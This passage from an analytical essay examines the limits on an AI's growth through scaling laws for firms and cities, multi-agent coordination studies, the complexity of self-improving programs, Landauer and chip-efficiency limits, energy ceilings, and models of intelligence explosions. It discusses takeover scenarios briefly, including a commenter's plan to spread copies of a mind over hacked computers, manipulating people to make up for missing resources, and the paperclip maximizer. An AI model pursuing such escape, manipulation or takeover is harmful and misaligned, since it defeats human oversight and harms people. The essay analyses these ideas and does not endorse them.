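With an exponent of 1, this would be the equation for exponential growth. With 0.85, assets grow in proportion to a power of the company's age, t^6.7, and a correction for small companies lowers the power to about 5.8, which fits the data. A company's assets then double each time its age increases by about 13 percent, which takes a little over a year for a 10-year-old company and more than six years for a 50-year-old one. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, but the equation has no maximum size, and Zhang and colleagues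 saw no sign of one in the data.

Geoffrey West, a physicist and one of Zhang's co-authors, has long compared companies with animals and cities. In mammals, energy intake rises with body mass m to the power 0.75, while the energy needed for upkeep rises in proportion to m. If intake is am^0.75 and upkeep is bm, no energy is left for growth once m reaches (a/b)^4. An animal stops growing at that mass even with unlimited food, because of how its body distributes energy.

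The Santa Fe Institute's *What Cities Can Tell Us About Companies* (2011) describes West's results for American cities. Roads, cables and other infrastructure grow with population to the power of about 0.8. Houston has ten times as many people as Baton Rouge, but only about six times as much infrastructure. Wages, patents and crime grow with population to the power of about 1.15, so large cities have more of them per person.

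| | What is measured | Exponent | Amount per unit of size after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | Energy intake | 0.75 | 56% |
| Company | Net income | 0.85 | 71% |
| City | Wages, patents | 1.15 | 141% |

Individual cities can lie far from the trend. Houston's average household income in 2008 was only 17 percent above Baton Rouge's, although an exponent of 1.15 would imply about 41 percent. If the trend were exact and a city could turn its extra activity into growth, the city would grow faster than exponentially, and the equations would reach infinity at a finite date, which is impossible. West expects a crash unless major innovations keep resetting the process. Each would have to come sooner than the last, and he does not think that can go on. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter who had doubted the singularity objected that cities depend on food and roads from outside, and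 guessed that the increasing returns would vanish if the figures included these.

Companies also disappear far more often than cities do. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found a half-life of about ten years (between 7 and 12, depending on the method). The risk hardly depends on age, so a company that has lasted fifty years is about as likely to disappear in the next ten as one that has lasted five. But the study counted any company that stopped reporting sales as having disappeared. Mergers and acquisitions, after which the staff and machines often carry on under another name, accounted for 45 percent of these cases. Bankruptcy and liquidation accounted for only 8 percent, and the causes of another 28 percent are unspecified.

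The market as a whole grows exponentially even though the average company in it does not. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because new companies constantly arrive and old ones leave, which fits Hanson's view that growth is spread across the whole economy. They do not know why the exponent for companies is 0.85, but suggest the cause is either the internal structure of companies or competition in a market of limited size. The cause matters a great deal for an AI because small changes in the exponent have large effects. Assets would grow as t^5 at an exponent of 0.8, as t^10 at 0.9, and exponentially at 1. An AI might escape a limit that comes from the way people work together, but competition for customers would be harder to escape.

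### What an AI could do that a firm cannot

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, compares corporations with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Only the differences that affect limits on growth matter here.

A firm cannot rewrite its workers' minds. It can train them, replace them or change their procedures, but according to Arbital, such efforts often end in bureaucracy. Very few firms have even tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. An AI could change the algorithms it thinks with, including those it uses to look for further improvements. It would then avoid a limit that firms face, but how much it could grow would depend on how much better the algorithms can get.

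A corporation doesn't make its employees think faster by hiring more of them. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, no number of people could program an operating system in one minute, for example. Thousands of engineers can design a better aircraft than any one of them could, because they can divide the work. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. An AI on faster chips could think faster at every step, so it could make decisions and train successors sooner, though it would still have to wait for deliveries, courts and customers.

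People in a firm can only share ideas by talking and writing, which is slow. An AI might instead hold a whole problem in one large mind, whose parts exchange information much faster than colleagues can. That would avoid some of the organising costs that Coase described. But a mind that large needs many chips with fast connections between them, so the AI would get around a limit on organisation by using more hardware.

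The members of a firm also have interests that differ from the firm's. Executives may pass up a profit for the firm because they could be prosecuted personally. Arbital gives the example of a firm that has a rival's chief executive assassinated, where much of the benefit would go to people other than those who had risked prison. Copies of an AI that share a single goal would not have this conflict. A copy of an experienced AI manager would also know everything the original knew, so Penrose's limit would nearly disappear. Compute would then limit the number of managers, and the argument from resources would apply more directly to such an AI than to any firm.

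Copies of the same mind might not cooperate. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter imagined copying their own mind onto a network of hacked computers, running it at ten times human speed, and taking over the world within one to ten years. Another replied that the copies would soon have different experiences and become more like identical twins than like one person. The sceptic added that people could issue security patches, seize the money or ban the hardware, none of which depends on a resource shortage.

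Corporations are limited by rivals and governments whose members think as fast as their own. Arbital suggests that an AI project could turn a two-month head start into an enormous lead, because two months is a long time for a mind that thinks very fast. Competitors would then no longer limit the project, but only if AI improvement had already become very fast, which is the point in dispute.

The claim most relevant to resources is that strongly superhuman thinking could make up for a lack of them, for instance by designing new organisms or nanotechnology, or by manipulating people. This claim also has the least evidence. Arbital mentions solving protein folding as a possible step. AI has since become very good at predicting protein shapes, but no AI has used this to build itself a factory, because knowing a protein's shape is only one part of designing a working organism.

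Last, the paperclip maximizer's goal is to turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people, whereas a firm's directors would object to being used as material. Having this goal would not give the AI any resources, but the AI would not stop for the reasons that make owners sell a company or managers go home.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks and uses tools, often alongside other agents. As of 2026, the need to train new members hardly limits the size of a team of agents, because an operator can start another copy of a trained model in moments. Coordinating the agents still takes a lot of work.

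*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams whose members all ran on the same model. In teams that worked well enough to benefit from more members, adding them first raised performance and then lowered it. The number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) grew with the square of the number of agents. In abstract algebra and formal logic, adding agents made the results worse, and one model, Llama 3.1 70B, was about 27 percent less accurate with eight agents than with one. The agents repeated each other and followed conflicting lines of reasoning, even though they were copies.

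If the effort spent on coordination grows with the square of team size, a team's output peaks and then falls as it adds agents. Suppose each agent spends 1 percent of its effort keeping up with each colleague. In a team of 11, each agent loses 10 percent of its effort. In a team of 51, each loses half, and the team does the work of about 25 independent agents. Beyond that, each additional agent takes more effort from the others than it contributes. In a team of 101, keeping up with colleagues takes all of every agent's effort, so no work gets done.

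How much a team loses depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools, prompts and compute. Teams did up to 81 percent better than a single agent on financial problems that divide into parts, and up to 70 percent worse on planning in which each step depends on the one before. Arbital describes the same pattern in firms, which do well on aircraft and badly at Go. Teams also gained less when a single agent was already good at the task.

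*Silo-Bench* (2026) isolated the effect of having to share information. Each agent in a team received only part of the input, while a single agent used for comparison received all of it. Teams of two had success rates 15 to 49 percent lower than the single agent's, and on the harder tasks, teams of fifty had success rates 80 to 100 percent lower. The single agent did only about 15 percentage points worse on the hardest tasks than on the easiest, so task difficulty explains little of the loss. These results support the idea that one large mind would have an advantage over many small ones, at least when the whole problem fits in the large mind.

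Larger teams can still get more done in total. When *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled teams from 10 to 20 agents, most models completed more tasks but became less efficient. Efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. The agents struggled to answer all the requests and hand in finished work on time. The models named in these studies were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and newer ones may coordinate better.

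A better structure reduces the effort lost to coordination, as it does in a firm. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that larger teams at first made each agent more efficient and then brought diminishing returns. It proposes restricting which agents communicate with each other. In the calculation above, if each agent kept up with only ten others, it would lose 10 percent of its effort in a team of any size, and a thousand agents would do the work of 900, provided that no important information got lost between the groups. Under either structure, agents coordinate by exchanging tokens, which take compute to process, so a badly coordinated team wastes chips and electricity rather than managers' time.

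## How high are the ceilings on software, chips and energy?

However well its copies work together, an AI can do only as much as its software gets out of its chips and its chips get out of their electricity. Its effective compute per second is the product of three numbers:

effective compute = S × F × P.

P is the power supply in watts, or joules per second. F is the number of FLOP a chip performs per joule. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and is the usual unit of AI computation. S is how much useful work the software gets out of each FLOP. Because the three numbers multiply, an AI with a fixed supply of electricity could still grow by raising S and F. Physics sets fairly firm ceilings on F and P, but mathematicians can prove a ceiling on S only for particular problems.

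### Can a program learn anything by rewriting itself?

One argument that self-improving software has a very low ceiling uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because any program that prints it has to contain the record.

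Now let a program A₁ write an improved version A₂, which writes A₃, and so on, with no information coming in from outside. Anyone who has A₁ can reproduce the hundredth version by running A₁ and stopping at the hundredth. To describe version n, then, we need only the text of A₁, a fixed amount of code to run it, and the number n. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, so, leaving out a much smaller term,

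complexity(Aₙ) ≤ complexity(A₁) + log₂ n + c,

where c is a constant. After a million versions the program has gained about 20 bits, and after a billion about 30.

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, listed an early form of this among the arguments against recursive self-improvement: a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine more complex than itself. Three months later he circulated a formal model in which a goal is a function that scores every output. One program improves on another if it scores higher in the same running time, and a program improves itself recursively if each version prints the next in an endless sequence of improvements. Yampolskiy reviewed Mahoney's proof that the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than log n, and took it to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

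The proof limits information, which is different from ability. In Mahoney's model, scores can rise forever while Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. The learning program and the number of games played are enough to describe the trained player, assuming that the program's random numbers come from a formula. The trained player therefore has almost the same complexity as the untrained one, even though it plays Go much better.

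Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Two programs whose shortest descriptions are equally long have the same complexity, even if one runs in a second and the other needs a billion years. Denis (2008) pointed out in *A model of RSI*, a reply on the mailing list where Mahoney had announced his model, that most programming problems are about this difference. Programmers often know a procedure that would give the right answer but take far too long, and they look for one that a real machine can finish. An AI that found faster procedures for its own code would add almost no information but could still become much more useful.

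A better program may even be simpler than a worse one. A table of every eclipse in the last thousand years takes more bits than the laws of motion, but it doesn't predict the next eclipse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *Complexity and Intelligence* that adding random bits to a program would raise its complexity without making it any better at mathematics. He added that if the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a program of about that length with unlimited memory could simulate the universe, including every civilization in it.

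Yampolskiy's review contains a related argument that a program cannot gain the ability to solve new problems by rewriting itself. If a program rewrites itself and then solves a problem it supposedly could not solve, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. But this only shows that "can solve" is a poor measure when it ignores time. Yudkowsky compared this kind of reasoning to the idea that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

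One mathematical limit on software is that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. A given program may be able to do this for all programs up to a certain size, but that size can exceed the program's own complexity by at most a small constant. Yudkowsky accepts this limit but thinks it is far too high to matter. He would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 states could do this for every machine with up to 50 states.

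The argument does apply to facts about the world. A closed program can't work out by thinking alone how a coin landed in another room or what a new drug does to the liver. In his exchange with Denis, Mahoney counted something as recursive self-improvement only if it used no outside information that was unavailable at the start, which excluded machine learning, education and evolution. Current AI systems learn from data and run experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Mahoney himself had given the example of a brain, an open system that is built from about 10 million bits of genetic information and can learn a billion bits. An open system is limited by how fast it can collect useful data, which depends on the pace of experiments.

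### A problem with a proven floor

Some problems do have a proven minimum number of operations. The most relevant one for AI is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, because neural networks spend most of their operations on it. The textbook method takes n^3 multiplications for two tables with n rows and n columns. If we cut each table into four blocks, that method needs eight products of blocks. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use only seven, plus some extra additions. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks reduces the count to about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

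By 2024 mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the true value to be 2, since any method has to write down the n^2 numbers in the answer. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Researchers outside the company have since reproduced that result. In November OpenAI released another proof, that nothing lower is achievable, along with a version of the result for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Together the two proofs put the exponent at exactly 9/4.

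| Method | Exponent | Multiplications for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best exponent in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

Nobody can use the apparent thousandfold gain in the last column. The new method takes C × n^2.25 operations, and the exponent does not determine C. OpenAI's first proof did not construct an algorithm. Pass (2026) did construct one, in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous. If C were a billion, the method would beat the textbook method only when n^0.75 was more than a billion, which means tables with over a trillion rows. Such a table has over 10^24 entries, more than all the world's computers can store.

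OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum of n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions for any exact method, at every table size n. The computer-checked version covers the exponent but not this minimum. For n = 10,000, the minimum is 500 million, so no exact method can beat the textbook method by more than a factor of 2,000.

This floor applies to the exact product of any two tables. An AI could use smaller tables, round its numbers more coarsely, skip entries close to zero, or learn the same skill from fewer examples, and none of this would contradict the theorem. A few whole tasks have a ceiling. Yampolskiy mentions checkers, which researchers have solved completely, so extra intelligence cannot improve on perfect play. Nobody has proved anything similar about learning, science or engineering.

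### Estimating the room left in AI software

Without a proof, people have to estimate the ceilings. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published a rough note in 2025 titled *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* It measures the remaining room for improvement in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and estimates about 12 for software.

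Forethought first estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 FLOP per second for about thirty years. It then assumes that training GPT-6, an OpenAI model that was still in the future, would take 10^29 FLOP, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each FLOP were as useful in the model as in the brain, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient, which leaves five orders of magnitude to gain.

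But the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind search. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for gains beyond the brain, bringing the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Every step here is an estimate. Nobody knows how many FLOP a brain performs, and published estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Forethought's figure of 10^29 FLOP for training GPT-6 is still an extrapolation, even though OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models. If training took 10^27 FLOP, the first gap would be three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the total would be 7 to 13. The gap also shrinks if we count how much one training run teaches a model, including medicine, law and dozens of languages, which is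 more than any person learns in a lifetime.

The figure of 4 to 10 comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), in which Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model how far AI could improve its own software. In a discussion of the paper, Davidson explained that he had interviewed people about possible improvements beyond the brain, asked them to guess how large the gains would be, and had others review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative", and that description applies to the larger part of Forethought's 12.

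Davidson and Houlden estimate that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the point at which AI has automated AI research. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they equate this to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. An AI might make that progress in much less time, or it might stall far below the ceiling.

### Landauer's limit

The ceiling for chips is much better established. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must give off heat.

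A memory cell holds one bit, which can be 0 or 1. To erase it, the computer sets it to 0, whatever it was before. The cell had two possible states before the erasure and has one afterwards. In physics, a system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasure therefore lowers the entropy of the cell by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. Hence Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

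Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this comes to 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

On Earth, cooling the chip does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Each erasure at 30 kelvin gives off only a tenth of the heat it would at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator then has to move that heat from 30 kelvin up to 300. Even a perfect refrigerator uses nine joules to move each joule, which exactly cancels the saving.

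To convert erasures into FLOP, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. When a chip multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps an 8-bit result, 16 bits go in and 8 come out, so it erases at least 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 10 bits per operation, the ceiling is 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought puts current chips at about 10^13, so the ceiling is 3.5 million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought rounds this down to 6.

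Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) allows a check on the starting point. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers and about twice that, nearly 3 × 10^12, with 8-bit numbers. Four years of improvement at 40 percent a year would multiply the 8-bit figure by 3.8, to about 10^13 in 2026. Forethought's figure was a little high when it appeared and is about right now, if the trend has held. At the same rate, chips would reach Landauer's limit in about 45 years.

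### How close real chips can get

Chips that worked right at Landauer's limit would be useless, because the random motion of heat would keep flipping their bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far conventional chips could go. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips.) Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

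energy per FLOP = QN + CLNV².

Q is the heat from switching one transistor. It probably has to be 10 to 100 times Landauer's limit to store a bit reliably, and Ho and colleagues use a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation, for which they use a range of 30 to 3,000 with 4-bit numbers. They assume each switch also charges one wire. L is the length of that wire, C its capacitance per metre, and V the voltage.

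They drew each input at random from its plausible range many times and found a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits. The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so the ceiling at 16 bits is a sixteenth of this, or 2.9 × 10^14, which is 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, so the remaining gain could be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, chips would reach the central estimate about 16 years after the H100.

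Ho and colleagues seem to have used the voltage V instead of V² when calculating the range for the wires, since their inputs give the published range only if V isn't squared. If their simulation contains the same error, the true ceiling is higher by at most a factor of four, which is within their margin of error.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) gives a lower estimate, with conventional chips only about ten times away from their ultimate limits. The estimates may differ partly because Sandia's figure concerns the energy of low-level operations inside the chip, while Ho and colleagues also allow for circuits that need fewer transistors and shorter wires for each FLOP.

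So conventional chips account for one to three of the six orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate, and the rest would need another kind of hardware. Even with the most favourable values for transistors and the wires left out, Ho's model gives about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per joule at 8 bits, less than a hundredth of Forethought's ceiling. The last two orders of magnitude would require a machine that uses no extra energy for reliability or control, and nobody knows how to build one.

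### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which stay unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits. Since no information is lost, Landauer's argument sets no minimum on the heat the gate gives off.

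But a long calculation leaves behind many intermediate bits, and erasing them would use up the energy that the reversible gates had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to clear these bits without erasing them. The computer works out the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the intermediate bits to their starting values. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires memory for everything the computer has not yet undone.

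Real circuits also lose energy through electrical resistance, and the usual remedy is to run them slowly. If a circuit charges a wire gradually over a time t, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t. A chip that runs at a tenth of the speed can perform about ten times as many operations per joule, but an AI would need ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. Reversible computing therefore saves energy but requires more hardware. This might suit a civilization that had run out of sunlight, but not a small AI that has trouble getting chips. At 2023 prices it would cost anyone more than it saved, since Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at only about $3,000.

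Reversible chips would also need a thorough redesign, which is why Ho and colleagues left them out. Sandia's researchers see them as the way to exceed the limits of conventional chips. Forethought says they may make the true ceiling higher than its estimate, but doesn't estimate by how much.

### Sunlight

Forethought starts its estimate of the power supply with the electricity AI already uses. Data centres take 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20 percent of that, so AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the total. Forethought assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent, and that solar power on Earth could increase the total supply 3,000 times. Together these would increase AI's power supply by a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

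Generating 3,000 times as much electricity from sunlight would require covering nearly half of the Earth's surface with solar panels, which is more than all its land. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average (a terawatt is a trillion watts), so 3,000 times as much is 10,500 terawatts. About 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the surface, and this estimate assumes that panels turn a quarter of it into electricity. Panels covering 1 percent of the surface, an area somewhat larger than the European Union, would supply 225 terawatts, or 64 times present generation. Combined with the hundredfold rise in AI's share, this gives just under four orders of magnitude instead of five.

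AI has also moved closer to this ceiling since Forethought wrote. According to the International Energy Agency, data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, at the top of Forethought's range, and the agency expects that to double by 2030. If AI already used 0.5 percent of the world's electricity, its share could rise only 60-fold before reaching 30 percent. These ceilings on supply don't account for how quickly anyone could build the panels.

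The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about four billion times as much as reaches Earth's surface. Forethought counts this as nine more orders of magnitude for a society that could surround the Sun with solar collectors.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Software, up to the efficiency of a brain | 5 | Guesses about the brain and about GPT-6 |
| Software, beyond the brain | 4 to 10 | Opinions from interviews |
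| Conventional chips | 2 | A model of circuits, uncertain by a factor of five |
| Other chips that erase bits | 4 | Landauer's limit and an assumed 10 erasures per FLOP |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | Measured sunlight, with a generous assumption about how much to capture |
| Energy from the whole Sun | 9 | The Sun's measured output |

Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Forethought estimates 12 orders of magnitude for software alone, 18 with better chips, 23 with all the energy it thinks is available on Earth, and 32 with the whole Sun. The energy figures are the best founded, but an AI would need an enormous amount of construction to use that much energy. The software figure is the least certain of the three, though improving software requires no construction.

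### Mahoney's figures

Mahoney's 2019 message contains a similar calculation for chips and energy, but not software. Two of its inputs are wrong. He put Landauer's limit at room temperature at 3 × 10^-20 joules, which is ten times too high. He also wrote that a bit operation in a transistor takes 10^-9 joules, which is almost 500 times too high. He derived that figure from the best supercomputers of the time, which performed 15 gigaflops per watt, or 15 billion FLOP per joule. He counted each FLOP as 32 bit operations, which gives 4.8 × 10^11 bit operations per joule, or about 2 × 10^-12 joules for each.

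| | Mahoney | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per bit operation in 2019 | 10^-9 J | 2 × 10^-12 J |
| Landauer's limit at room temperature | 3 × 10^-20 J | 2.9 × 10^-21 J |
| Possible gain in efficiency | 30 billion-fold | 700 million-fold |
| Bit operations per second on all sunlight reaching the ground | 10^36 | 3 × 10^37 |
| Bit operations per second on the Sun's whole output | 10^47 | 10^49 |

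The last row assumes a shell of collectors around the Sun at 10,000 times the Earth's distance, so large that its outside would cool to a few degrees above absolute zero. The shell would need no extra energy for cooling, because it would radiate its heat straight into space, and erasing a bit at that temperature takes far less energy than on Earth. Mahoney assumed a temperature of 3 kelvin, but I estimate it would be closer to 4, based on the heat the shell would have to radiate.

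Mahoney's figure for the world's computing capacity in 2019, 10^20 bit operations per second, was probably too low as well. At 2 × 10^-12 joules per operation, this would take only 0.2 gigawatts, the output of one small power station, and the world's computers used far more. He also expected the efficiency of chips to double at most before transistors stopped shrinking, but Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had been doubling every two years.

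His conclusion that physics rules out a singularity still holds, because it requires only a finite ceiling. At the rate he assumed, a factor of ten every five years, raising the ceiling a hundredfold postpones the end of growth by ten years. He also cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the whole observable universe could perform about 10^120 operations over its lifetime, which is still finite. But his calculation doesn't show that the ceiling is low. The corrected limit for sunlight on Earth is 17 orders of magnitude above the capacity he gave for 2019.

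### Is the ceiling low?

To see whether an AI would reach the ceiling while still smaller than civilization, suppose that each human brain is a computer performing 10^15 FLOP a second, the figure implied by Forethought. Eight billion brains then perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP a second. At today's efficiency, AI chips drawing 10 gigawatts, about 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, perform 10^23, the equivalent of 100 million brains. If conventional chips reached the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, the same 10 gigawatts would support about 10^25, more than all human brains combined. The brain figure could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but even if it is that much too low, the hundredfold increase in power needed to compensate would be well within what the Earth can supply.

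So physics does not keep an AI small. A low ceiling would be easier to defend for an AI that cannot get new chips or more power, because F and P are then fixed and only S can grow. If that AI had a hundred-thousandth of the world's compute, it would need software gains of five orders of magnitude to match everyone else's effective compute, provided that the others did not get the same software. Even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for software gains is six orders of magnitude. But that range is largely guesswork, and the AI would have to find the improvements one by one on the chips it already had, using some of the compute it was trying to save on each discovery.

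## Does improvement on fixed hardware speed up or die out?

Each improvement in an AI's software frees some of its chips for more research, so one improvement could speed up the next even if the AI never got another chip. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. Whether progress speeds up or dies out depends on whether the AI's capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

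### The growth equation

Recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of the software and L the number of researchers working on it. Then

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

δ is the productivity of a single researcher. λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.8, they make it only 1.74 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed team would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, that percentage falls by about a quarter each time efficiency doubles.

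When AI systems do all the research, L depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed amount of compute C, and suitable units, L = CA. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a philosopher at Oxford University, puts this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

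(dA/dt)/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate keeps falling. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 0.8 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9 months | 1 year | 16 months |
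| Fifth doubling | 4 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| Tenth doubling | 1 month | 1 year | 12 years |
| Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 3.9 years | 10 years | 47 years |

With β at 0.4, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 4.1 years. With β at 1.2, progress becomes very slow, but it never stops and has no maximum. An AI whose progress "dies out" in this sense could still make its software a thousand times better within half a century.

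The amount of compute, C, is a constant in the equation. It affects how fast the software improves, but only λ and β determine whether improvement speeds up or dies out. The effect on speed can be enormous. If λ is 0.8, an AI running on a hundred-thousandth of the world's compute improves only a ten-thousandth as fast as one running the same software on all of it. If the larger AI takes a year for its first doubling, the smaller one takes 10,000 years, unless it can copy improvements that others have made. For an AI that starts very small, this slowness is a more serious obstacle than any ceiling on software.

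The letter r has several meanings in papers on this subject. It was a growth rate in the logistic equation. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while other authors use it for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 when growth accelerates, but they are different numbers. For example, with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, Ord's r is 1.4 and the ratio is 2. Two papers discussed below use r for the price of compute and for the basic productivity of research.

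The ratio λ/β can be estimated from history. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, then in Jones's equation L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1, exactly the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. The paper also lists other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Those would give ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1, so we can't tell from the historical record which side of the boundary AI research is on.

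### Why growth cannot reach infinity on a fixed schedule

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can do any research. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

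Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that A goes to infinity in finite time only if two conditions hold:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... is infinite.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the generation times add up to a finite time, infinitely many generations finish within it, and A passes every level as long as the gains don't shrink too quickly.

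Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so a singularity occurs then. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so they never produce a singularity, however large the improvement per generation.

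Generation times almost certainly can't approach zero. Ord mentions improvement loops that take decades, such as designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines, and others that take months, such as improving how a model learns from its main training data. A model can take just seconds to redesign the program that gives it tasks and tools, but this changes only a small part of the system, and Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

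This rules out an infinite result but not a very large one. Suppose each generation takes six months, and the generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After five years, efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^55, or about 36 million billion. By the end of the ninth generation, half a year earlier, it would already have passed the twelve orders of magnitude by which Forethought estimated software could still improve. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a true infinity. His result gives a practical reason to track generation time, since a lab whose generation time is falling quickly is a different case from one whose models only improve a great deal each year.

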